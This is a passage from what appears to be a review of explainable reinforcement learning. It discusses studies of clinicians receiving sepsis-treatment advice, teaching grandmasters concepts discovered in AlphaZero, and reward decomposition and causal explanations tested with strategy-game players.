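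Hamm tested these with 26 people "from industry and science". Their understanding improved by 19% to 61%, depending on the task, and their trust rose by 0.22 on a five-point scale. These results are encouraging for people with a technical background, but Hamm does not identify the participants as working controllers in the summary. The rise in trust is also hard to judge, because more trust is an improvement only if it is warranted. A better result would be trust that rises and falls with the quality of the advice.

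Another way to win acceptance is to give experts advice that resembles what they would have done anyway, as the MAHALO trials did with controllers. Some clinicians in the think-aloud study wanted something similar, and one said he could be convinced by a system that agreed with his own decisions 95% of the time. Such advice could save experts time, but it gives them little reason to think again and may confirm a mistake they are about to make.

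### Reasons for a choice and grounds for checking it

Most of the explanations in these studies describe how the agent arrived at its advice. An expert who has to accept or reject the advice also needs information she can compare with her own knowledge of the patient or the traffic. The explanations vary a good deal in how much of this information they include.

| Explanation | What it shows about the agent | What the expert could check |
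|---|---|---|
| Measurements that placed the patient in a state | How the agent grouped the patient | Whether the grouping leaves out something important |
| Gap between Q-values | How firmly the agent prefers this dose | Very little, as nothing at the bedside corresponds to the gap |
| Several treatments with scores and past use | How the agent ranks the alternatives | Whether the ranking makes sense, and whether doctors actually use the treatment |
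| Predicted effect on mortality | The outcome the agent expects | Whether the prediction is plausible |
| Influential training patients | Which records shaped the advice | Whether those patients resemble this one |

Clinicians in the think-aloud study valued seeing alternatives and outcomes. One said that seeing the outcomes of different decisions in a similar case would be the most convincing reason to change her own. Others distrusted the figures on what doctors usually do, because they thought doctors often make the wrong decision.

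Outcomes in similar cases can be misleading. If patients who received a vasopressor died more often, the drug may have harmed them, or doctors may have given it to the sickest. A doctor needs to see how many similar patients there were and how they differed from hers. In the simulated ward, however, doctors rated the influential training patients the least useful of the four explanations, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. This was also one of the wordier explanations, and few doctors will read three case histories while a nurse waits for a dose. Checking is much easier when the evidence is visible. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports this benefit for chest X-rays, where a reader can look directly at the spot an explanation points to.

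A recent experiment shows that alternatives do not automatically help. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave six complex sepsis cases to 228 critical care physicians. Their system finds the 100 most similar situations in past records and compares death rates between treatments, without using reinforcement learning. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand, so this study could measure the quality of decisions. Each physician saw advice in one of three formats and also treated one case without advice.

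| Advice | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No advice format produced significantly different results from having no advice, but physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. The researchers had expected less directive advice to protect physicians from bad recommendations, but it did not. When a single recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a similar treatment, for example by keeping the fluid and changing the vasopressor, and these adjusted plans were far more often top-rated than plans that differed more from the recommendation. Some physicians who saw several options complained that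 the recommendations conflicted but had similar confidence. A list of options gives an expert a reason to choose one only if it also shows how they differ.

The study also found that the system's recommendations scored better overall than the doctors' decisions on the records of 6,928 patients. This advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments varied widely. Telling a physician that the patient belongs to one of these groups, before showing any explanation, would give them a better reason for caution than a list of important variables. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that designers could flag such cases on the screen.

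### Do explanations make wrong advice more persuasive?

Some researchers worry that explanations do harm. A doctor who sees reasons beside a recommendation may take their mere presence as a sign that the recommendation is sound, check it less carefully, and follow more bad advice than she would have without the reasons.

In their eye-tracking paper, Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with people outside medicine that fits this account closely. AI advice influenced participants more when it came with an explanation, and the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. The paper also cites a study of a tool for choosing antidepressants, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from being misled by deliberately poor recommendations. This study is weaker support because it shows that explanations failed to prevent errors, not that they caused them.

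The sepsis studies had mixed results. Explanations made the 24 clinicians who thought aloud more confident, but these clinicians did not follow the advice more often. Some of their confidence had no proper basis, because the chart of measurements did not explain the choice of treatment. The 86 doctors did not move their doses any further when the advice came with an explanation. An explanation can even reduce reliance, as it did for the clinician who rejected a recommendation because the reasons made no sense to her.

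These findings are evidence against a large general effect of explanations on reliance. They cannot show what happens when the advice is wrong, because neither study established which recommendations were wrong. In the simulated ward the researchers did know, but every doctor saw the explanations, so there was no comparison group without them. Nagendran and colleagues describe the experiment that would answer the question by testing safe and unsafe advice, each with a good explanation, a poor one or none.

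The 2026 experiment suggests that a recommendation can mislead experts even when an explanation adds little to its influence. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. The physicians were experienced specialists, and the poor recommendations were a real system's mistakes, not doses that researchers had exaggerated to make them dangerous.

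## Chess grandmasters: teaching experts what an agent has learned

AlphaZero, a DeepMind agent that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, plays far better than any person. A grandmaster who disagrees with it can therefore be fairly sure that she is wrong, whereas nobody could say who was right when a doctor and the AI Clinician disagreed about a dose. The grandmaster may want to know what the agent has learned that she has not, even though she has no advice to accept or reject.

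In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for chess knowledge that human experts lack and tried to teach it to four of the world's best players. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result for the game. The search uses the network to explore many possible continuations before the agent moves.

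### Looking for ideas that already have names

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already searched the same agent for concepts that chess players know. They defined a concept as something a program could calculate from the position, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops. They took some concepts from the chess engine Stockfish and programmed 116 themselves. They then trained probes to predict each concept from the activity in each layer of AlphaZero's network, mostly using about 100,000 positions from human games.

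The probes recovered many human concepts, at least in part, although AlphaZero had never trained on human games. The piece values implicit in its network also settled close to those in beginners' books.

A probe needs labelled examples, so probing can find only concepts that somebody has thought to look for. Probe accuracy typically rose through the first ten or so of the network's twenty main layers and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the later layers were either selecting moves or computing something not on their list of concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar pattern in a different chess network. Human concepts were up to 85% recoverable in its early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones.

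### Finding a concept by comparing plans

Schut and colleagues needed a method that worked without labels. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, much as Hilton and colleagues did for buzzsaws. In layer 19, the activity for one position is a list of 16,384 numbers, and a direction is a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

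To find the weights, the researchers used AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred line of play and also explores lines that it rates lower. If the preferred plan has a point, something should be more present along it than along the rejected lines. The researchers looked for the simplest direction $v$ that fits this description:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\mathsf T} z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v^{\mathsf T} z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and } j$$

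Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activity $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the activity at the same depth in a line that goes wrong at move $j$. The quantity $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the total size of the weights, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. (A list of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so the calculation also needs some positive margin.)

Suppose the layer had only three numbers, which were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 in the preferred line and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 in a rejected one. Putting all the weight on the first number fits, because it gives 0.9 against 0.2, but so does putting a negative weight on the third number alone. Comparing the preferred line with several rejected lines, at several depths, rules out many of the directions that fit only by accident. For plans meant to prevent something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

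The researchers concentrated on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, because the difference probably reflects an idea the agent learned late. To choose which layers of the network to study, they ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through it and counted the independent directions in the resulting activity. Layer 19 had 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something the grandmasters' games lack, but it does not show that the difference is useful or that anyone could learn it.

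### What the two filters exclude

Many directions found this way fit only one position or represent ideas players already know. The first filter therefore tests whether another network can learn the concept. The researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where the concept's direction separates the preferred line from a rejected one. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the finished agent on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to copy the finished agent's move probabilities on some prototypes, then tested it on others.

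A concept passes if the student lacks it at first and then improves on positions it has not seen. The filter excludes concepts that do not carry over to new positions or do not help in choosing a move. It removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved much less than those trained on prototypes. The difference held even when the test positions were random, so the prototypes seem to have taught something broader than one concept.

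The second filter tests novelty. It measures how well the concept can be rebuilt from the main directions in the network's activity on human games, and compares this with AlphaZero's games:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}} \Big\rVert^2$$

Each minimum is the part of the concept left unexplained by the best reconstruction from $k$ directions. If the human directions leave 0.5 unexplained and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the novelty score is 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which excludes ideas that human games express equally well. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

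The surviving concepts are ideas that AlphaZero's games express better than human games do, as measured inside AlphaZero's own network. They are not necessarily absent from human chess. Schut and colleagues accept that a surviving concept may be closely related to a familiar one, such as sacrificing material, but used in positions where people would not normally consider it.

### Four players and thirteen concepts

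All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. In the first stage, the players tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, or what the concepts were.

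A puzzle counted as solved if the player's answer matched AlphaZero's solution.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper reports +6% for the fourth player, which would fit 7 of 16.) Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

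Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose in eight cases, stayed the same in three and fell in two, always by whole puzzles, so it must be at least about 0.3. If we count only the direction of the ten changes and ignore their size, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time. The evidence for an improvement is reasonable but weaker than reported.

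A larger difficulty is explaining why the players improved. They may have learned the concepts, or they may have realised in the second stage that the answers were usually strange and started looking for strange moves. The researchers raise the second possibility, but reply that players at this level routinely look for unobvious ideas anyway. The new puzzles may also have been easier. Because the puzzles were allocated at random, any difference in difficulty would be due to chance, but with four puzzles per concept that difference could be large.

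The grandmaster study lacked the comparison used for the student networks. A second group of players could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games in the second stage, then tried the same final puzzles. If they had improved just as much, the grandmasters' improvement could not be attributed to the selected concepts. Finding enough players of this strength would be hard, but the same players could have studied prototypes for some concepts and random positions for others.

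The work shows that elite players can match more of AlphaZero's choices after studying its solutions. Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, which is a fair description.

### A reader who can do without words

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster played bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 first. Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn move has weakened Black's king. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn on h6.

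Another puzzle for the same concept has a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving piece placement. They admit that this description may not capture the concept, and that the link between the two positions is not immediately clear. The grandmaster who studied this concept still improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

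The method depends on what such a player brings to it. She can read a line of moves, see what each one threatens and work out why the obvious alternative fails. The researchers chose examples partly to avoid the errors that a written description could introduce, and they expect that other people would need a different kind of teaching. A beginner with the same sheet of puzzles would have a list of moves to memorise. (Short films of an agent's behaviour also teach lay people by example, but those people are learning to predict the agent, not to play like it.)

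The grandmaster's purpose is also unusual, because she wants to get better at playing chess without the agent. A developer studies an agent's internal features to find faults, and a doctor wants a basis for checking a dose.

### Do examples without words explain anything?

The best argument for calling these puzzles an explanation is that an explanation should improve what a person can do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes three standards for machine learning that the AI researcher Donald Michie set out in 1988. A weak learner improves its own predictions from data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner communicates it in a form that measurably improves a person's performance. By the third standard, a set of puzzles that helps a grandmaster solve new ones is a better explanation than a fluent paragraph that doesn't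 improve the grandmaster's performance.

Requiring an explanation to be entirely in words may also distort it, because describing a new chess idea in existing terms makes it sound like an old one. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines have different concepts, and that understanding a machine's concepts will take new words. Chess coaches have long taught themes through sets of puzzles, and these are generally accepted as part of an explanation.

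One argument against counting this improvement as evidence of explanation is that the same procedure also taught a neural network. The student network copied the trained agent's moves on the prototypes and got better on new ones, but it would be odd to say that anyone had explained anything to it. If improved performance were enough, playing any strong opponent would count as receiving an explanation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that human Go players improved after seeing superhuman agents' moves, even though those moves were not chosen to explain anything.

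An explanation should also give the learner a claim to dispute. A player who is told "the pawn on h6 makes the sacrifice work" can remove the pawn and check. Without such a claim, a player who has absorbed a pattern cannot say where it stops applying, and can pass it on only by sharing the same puzzles. Michie's standards lend some support to this requirement, since an ultra-strong learner has to communicate a hypothesis that it can already state. The chess study meets the test of performance, but it does not provide a stated hypothesis.

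The grandmasters' comments fall somewhere between these views. One wrote that the quiet queen move stops a knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn and will be useful if White later advances on the other side of the board. These are good reasons, but the player supplied them. The examples gave an expert material to explain each position, but the idea connecting the positions still had no name. That is enough for someone who wants to play better chess, but it would not be enough for a safety inspector, who has to state in advance when an agent's habit will fail.

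### Attempts to supply the words

Adding written explanations does not reliably help people learn. In experiments reported in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), people learned a game equivalent to noughts and crosses from examples accompanied by text and pictures. These explanations could raise or lower their performance. According to *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations written by language models were not yet good enough to teach people a strategy for choosing what to learn next.

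Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest replacing the fixed set of puzzles with a conversation. Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study. They imagine AlphaZero paired with a language model that works out what a player understands, gives the new concept a made-up name such as "super_chess_37", and sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. The player could ask why her own move was worse, which the four grandmasters could not do. A controlled test would be harder, though, because every player would get a different lesson.

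*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) presents a system that produces explanations in words for the chess engine Stockfish. The researchers asked language models for motifs, short programs that explain why one move is better than another. A motif should return "true" for positions that follow the better move and "false" for positions that follow the worse one. A motif such as "Black has a pawn on d6" might separate the few positions a model has been shown but have nothing to do with the advantage. To catch such motifs, the researchers added positions that follow the better move but in which a later mistake loses the advantage.

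They tested every motif on eight new positions of each of the three kinds and scored it by the lowest of the three accuracies. When simply asked for motifs, the models averaged between 3% and 17%. Their own method, BinProp, first has a model build a library of motifs that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, then selects those that fit the move. This raised the averages to between 17% and 30%.

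These figures are more useful for comparing motifs than as marks out of a hundred. Tossing a coin for every position would average about 35%, because its errors would be spread evenly, whereas a real motif is often wrong on all eight similar positions together. Sets of motifs with higher scores matched Stockfish's choice of the better continuation more often.

Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so an even split remains possible. Press and Golubev did not test whether the explanations helped anyone find better moves, and they do not claim that the motifs match the engine's internal reasoning.

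Most of the models' libraries also include a lead in material and possession of both bishops. Players have long had words for those ideas, and McGrath and colleagues could already probe for them in 2022.

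## End users: reward bars and causal answers in strategy games

End users usually can't infer the reasons behind a sequence of moves as a chess grandmaster can, so someone has to put the explanation into words for them. Researchers have tried two ways of doing this with people who have no AI training, mostly using strategy games. One is to name each part of the agent's reward. The other is to answer "why?" and "why not?" questions using a graph of what the agent's actions lead to.

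### Splitting a Q-value into named parts

Reward decomposition separates the gains and losses behind the warehouse robot's Q-values of 6.2 for left and 5.8 for right. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from the observation that many reward rules are already sums:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a)$$

Each $c$ is a type of reward. The robot has three: delivery (+10), battery (the −0.1 for every step) and collision (−20). The return is a discounted sum of rewards, so adding it up type by type gives the same total as adding it up step by step. The same goes for the expected return:

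$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

The agent learns one Q-value per type and takes the action with the highest total. At the junction, the robot's values might look like this:

| Part | Left | Right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 9.0 | 8.1 | +0.9 |
| Battery | −1.3 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| Collision | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | 6.2 | 5.8 | +0.4 |

The parts are easier to interpret than the total. Dividing the collision values by the penalty of 20 gives an expected risk of roughly 7.5% on the left and 2.5% on the right, which a shift supervisor could question. The actual risks are slightly higher because the discount shrinks the values of later collisions.

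The parts add up correctly only if they all describe the same future behaviour. An older method, meant to speed up learning, calculates each part as if the agent will do whatever is best for that part alone from the next step on. The robot's delivery value would then be calculated as if it will drive to the bay, and its collision value as if it will park in a corner. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried this method in a small grid world. The agent stayed directly below a treasure, driving into a wall until time ran out, because one of its values included gold from a later detour that it never made.

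Their own method first finds the action with the highest total in the next state $s'$, then moves every part towards the value of that action:

$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a'), \qquad \text{target for } Q_c(s,a) = r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+)$$

They proved that each part converges to its correct value when the agent stores its values in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, although a simple network came very close to the exact values in the grid world.

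### The shortest list of reasons that justifies the choice

The last column of the table is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive $\Delta_c$ is a reason for the chosen action $a_1$, and a negative one is a reason for the alternative $a_2$. Three numbers are easy to read, but the reward for an agent that plays the game Dota 2 has more than ten types. The minimal sufficient explanation shortens the list. It adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action, then looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them:

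$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|, \qquad \text{MSX}^+ = \text{smallest set } M \text{ with } \sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c > d$$

For the robot's left turn, $d$ is 1.0. Delivery contributes only 0.9, but adding battery brings the sum to 1.4, so justifying the turn takes both advantages.

A second set shows why the agent needed all of those advantages. The method leaves out the smallest of them and looks for the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the rest:

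$$v = \sum_{c\in \text{MSX}^+}\Delta_c - \min_{c\in \text{MSX}^+}\Delta_c, \qquad \text{MSX}^- = \text{smallest set } M \text{ with } \sum_{c\in M}|\Delta_c| > v$$

Here $M$ contains only disadvantages. Without battery, the remaining advantage is 0.9, which is less than the collision disadvantage of 1.0. In words, the robot went left because quicker delivery and lower battery use together outweigh a higher risk of collision. If the collision disadvantage had been 0.8, delivery alone would have been enough and battery would not have been needed.

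The method keeps the parts of the reward that decide the agent's choice, which may not be the parts the reader cares about. Suppose the robot also had a penalty for noise that favoured right by 1.2, and left's delivery advantage was 2.5. The explanation would then compare delivery with noise and omit the collision risk, the only part that matters to a passer-by.

### Students and a tank

Juozapaitis and colleagues wrote for practitioners, but some of them also worked on a study of people without AI training, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020). The study recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. About half were studying engineering, and 78% had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours, so they were not quite representative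 of the general public.

The researchers built a simple game in which the agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants and must attack something at every turn. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for harming friends or taking damage. Each participant watched 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted the target and gave a reason, then saw what the tank did, with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The bars showed six types of reward for each of the four possible attacks, 24 bars in all.

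At the end, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers marked the descriptions out of 100, with small bonuses and deductions, for four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

People who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The gap, inferred from the published variance figures, was about 23 points, while individual scores within groups typically varied by about 31. Neither explanation alone improved scores significantly compared with no explanation. These results don't establish that both together are better than reward bars alone, because that would require comparing those two groups directly. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did significantly better than people who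 had not (p = 0.012), while the difference for saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

The marking scheme may have favoured participants who saw the reward bars. The tutorial described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and anyone who wrote that the agent maximises its score earned 25 points. Of the 46 people who wrote this, 36 had seen the bars.

A flaw in the agent provides better evidence, because no tutorial mentioned it. The bars showed large expected penalties for harming friends even when the tank was attacking an enemy, although the trained agent seemed never to attack a friend if it had another choice. The penalties appeared because the training algorithm learned values for an agent that still made occasional random moves, some of which hit friends. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight were among the half who saw the bars. If the bars made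 no difference, the probability of that would be about 1 in 256. Still, more than 50 others saw the bars and did not mention the flaw.

The corresponding evidence for saliency maps is weak. Of the fifteen people who noticed that the tank became reckless when it was about to die, ten had seen the maps, but chance alone could easily produce that split.

### Predicting the next move

Results for prediction depended heavily on the decision.

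| Decisions | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly |
| 3, 4 and 7, which involved an enemy tank | The two groups with reward bars did best |
| 6, 9 and 11 | People with both explanations did worst, and people with none did best |
| 10 and 12 | No group beat random guessing, and nobody in the group with only reward bars got decision 10 right |

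Reward bars can help people work out what an agent will do, as the example of enemy tanks shows. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. Most people expected it to protect a friendly city from a tank, and 77% got decision 4 wrong. None of the six bars was for destroying a tank, so a person who studied them had a chance of working out that the agent would ignore it. Of the 19 people who got decision 4 right, 13 had seen the bars.

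Anderson and colleagues analysed the decisions separately because opposite effects would have cancelled out in a combined score. They concluded that it is still unclear whether reward bars help people predict the agent's actions. This result matters more to the passer-by than the scores for describing the agent, because the passer-by mainly wants to know what the robot will do next.

The bars changed how people made predictions, and participants who saw only reward bars were partly learning to predict the display. In an average of 3.5 of their 14 answers, they guessed what the next bars would look like and predicted the action from that, compared with 1.0 for those who saw only saliency maps. They also referred to the state of the game less often (9.1 times, compared with 11.6 for people without explanations).

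People who saw the reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. Seeing both explanations added more time than the bars and maps did separately, even when those two increases were added together. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), a shorter account of the same study, the group with both ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. One participant wrote that it was "confusing all around". The study's design somewhat exaggerates the added difficulty, because people with both explanations could look at four rows of saliency maps, while people with maps alone had only one.

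Among people who saw neither explanation, those with more experience of strategy games tended to give better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44), but this was not the case among those who saw only reward bars (−0.02). Perhaps novices learned something from the bars that experienced players could work out for themselves. With about thirty people per group, this is only a hypothesis to test.

Saulières lists six works that combine reward decomposition with another kind of explanation. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) paired reward bars with policy summaries in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They asked people to identify the priorities of agents that drove on a highway or played Pacman. Reward bars helped in both games, but the task favored them because they display almost exactly what people had to identify.

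Users can also know an agent's priorities without knowing what to do about them. Milani and colleagues accept that reward-based explanations may help lay people, but want further steps to make them actionable. For example, a passer-by who learns that the left aisle carries a 7.5% risk of collision still has to decide whether to step out.

### Answering "why?" and "why not?" from a graph

Reward bars show what the agent expects to gain, but not how an action leads to that gain. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with a graph of causes and effects. Its example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a war game in which players build bases and armies.

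The graph has nine variables, including the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and soldiers. Its arrows end at destroyed enemy units and destroyed enemy buildings, which stand for the agent's goals. Each arrow belongs to an action. For example, the arrows from depots and barracks to soldiers both belong to the action "train soldiers".

The researchers draw the arrows by hand. While the agent is learning, the software uses regression to estimate the size of each effect, such as how many soldiers the agent will have after training some, given how many depots and barracks it has.

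To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the software follows the arrows from depots to soldiers to destroyed units and buildings. If the chain is longer, it keeps the beginning and end and omits the middle. For example, if the warehouse robot turns left to shorten its route, which lets it arrive earlier, unload earlier and deliver the parcel, the explanation might be "to shorten the route, so that unloading starts earlier and the parcel is delivered".

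The software answers a "why not?" question by comparison. If a player asks why the agent did not build barracks, the software uses the learned effects to calculate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice, then compares those conditions with the actual game. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot and would need three. The player is told that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. This answer leaves out how many depots the agent would need, which is probably what a player would most like to know.

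A more serious weakness is that the answer to a "why?" question depends on the graph and the current state of the game, not on the agent's policy. If an agent built a depot at random, the software would give the same sensible reason for it. Madumal and colleagues found that the learned effects predicted about 95% of the trained agents' actions in StarCraft II, so the explanations at least agree with the agent's behaviour most of the time in that game. In five simpler tasks, the learned effects predicted only between 57% and 86% of actions.

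### What the causal answers did for players

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and divided them into four groups of 30. One group watched the agent play without explanations. A second received statements that an action was likely to increase a certain variable. A third could ask "why?" and "why not?" and received causal answers with the relevant part of the graph. The fourth received more detailed causal answers that included the agent's smallest actions.

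After five training clips, everyone watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so a person who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16. The researchers also did a second scoring that counted only the correct predictions.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | Correct predictions out of 8 |
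|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 5.5 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| None | 8.53 | 4.2 |

Causal answers led to significantly higher scores than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the statements about variables (p = 0.034). Compared with no explanation, they led to a little more than one extra correct prediction in eight. The detailed version was not significantly better than either of these alternatives or significantly worse than the shorter causal version, so the study does not show how much detail is best.

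On five-point scales, people rated the causal answers higher than the statements about variables, by about one point for sufficient detail, 0.9 for completeness and 0.7 for satisfaction. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent were only 0.4 higher, which was not a significant difference. The ratings therefore agree only partly with the predictions.

Trust did not change significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy StarCraft player. If the agent is not trustworthy, the lack of change is a good result, because explanations should not make people trust such a player more.

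A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), examined how people explain an agent's actions in their own words. Thirty people wrote 240 explanations of a StarCraft II agent, and mostly mentioned a later action that the current one made possible. For example, they might say that the agent builds barracks so that it can train soldiers, who will then destroy the enemy. The researchers built this pattern, "A enables B and B causes C", into their answers. In a test with 90 people, these answers led to better results than two other kinds of explanation. However, the preference for later actions may partly reflect the set-up, because participants had to predict the agent's next action just before writing each explanation.

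### Letting experts choose the vocabulary

Someone has to draw Madumal's graph before training starts, and in a complicated game a single researcher may leave out things that any good player would consider obvious. In *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), domain experts choose the variables instead, and the software learns the links between them from recorded games.

The experts fix the vocabulary in four stages. Each expert first watches selected replays and proposes variables, with a name, a definition and a reason for including each one. The experts then discuss disagreements while looking at the same piece of play, so that one person can change the outcome by pointing to a situation in which a proposed variable fails. In the third stage they vote, and can weight each vote by confidence:

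$$S_j = \frac{\sum_i c_{ij}\, v_{ij}}{\sum_i c_{ij}}$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is 1 if expert $i$ accepts variable $j$ and 0 if not, and $c_{ij}$ is that expert's confidence. If two experts accept a variable with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and a third rejects it with 0.5, the score is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. Variables that score above a chosen threshold go into the vocabulary. Programmers then write a rule to extract each variable from the game and check the rule against the experts' labels on new examples.

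For each pair of variables, the software then estimates how much a rise in one changes the other while the rest stay the same. It draws a link if the 95% interval for that effect excludes zero. One graph covers the agent's play in general, and another can show the strength of each link at a particular moment.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on MicroRTS, a small strategy game, using variables such as the number of ranged or heavy units on each side. In one position, the graph had a positive link from the agent's barracks to its ranged units and a negative link from its ranged units to the enemy's heavy units. The agent then built a barracks and a ranged unit, which destroyed an enemy heavy unit.

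Eight people took part in an exploratory study. Each had played strategy games for more than seven years, so they were domain experts rather than end users. Each answered two questions about what would happen next, one using the graph for that moment and the other using earlier game states and importance scores for each variable. All eight were right with the graph and four were right without it, so four people did better with the graph and none did worse. Luck alone would produce that result about one time in sixteen. One of the example questions was which type of unit an increase in enemy heavy units would affect first. Answering it is close to reading a link off the graph.

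The experts gave the graphs average ratings of 3.75 to 4.75 out of 5 for explanation and trust, but rated no alternative for comparison. One expert was puzzled by two negative links that ran in both directions between ranged and heavy units. After the experimenter explained them, the expert understood that the agent was trading one type of unit off against the other, but an end user at home would have no experimenter to ask. Those links were also among the least certain, since both disappeared from one of the general graphs when the researchers raised the threshold from 95% to 99%.

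### Whose account does the reader learn?

The people who name the rewards and design the causal graphs decide in advance what an explanation can mention. A critic could therefore argue that readers learn the designers' account of the agent and mistake it for the agent's own reasons.

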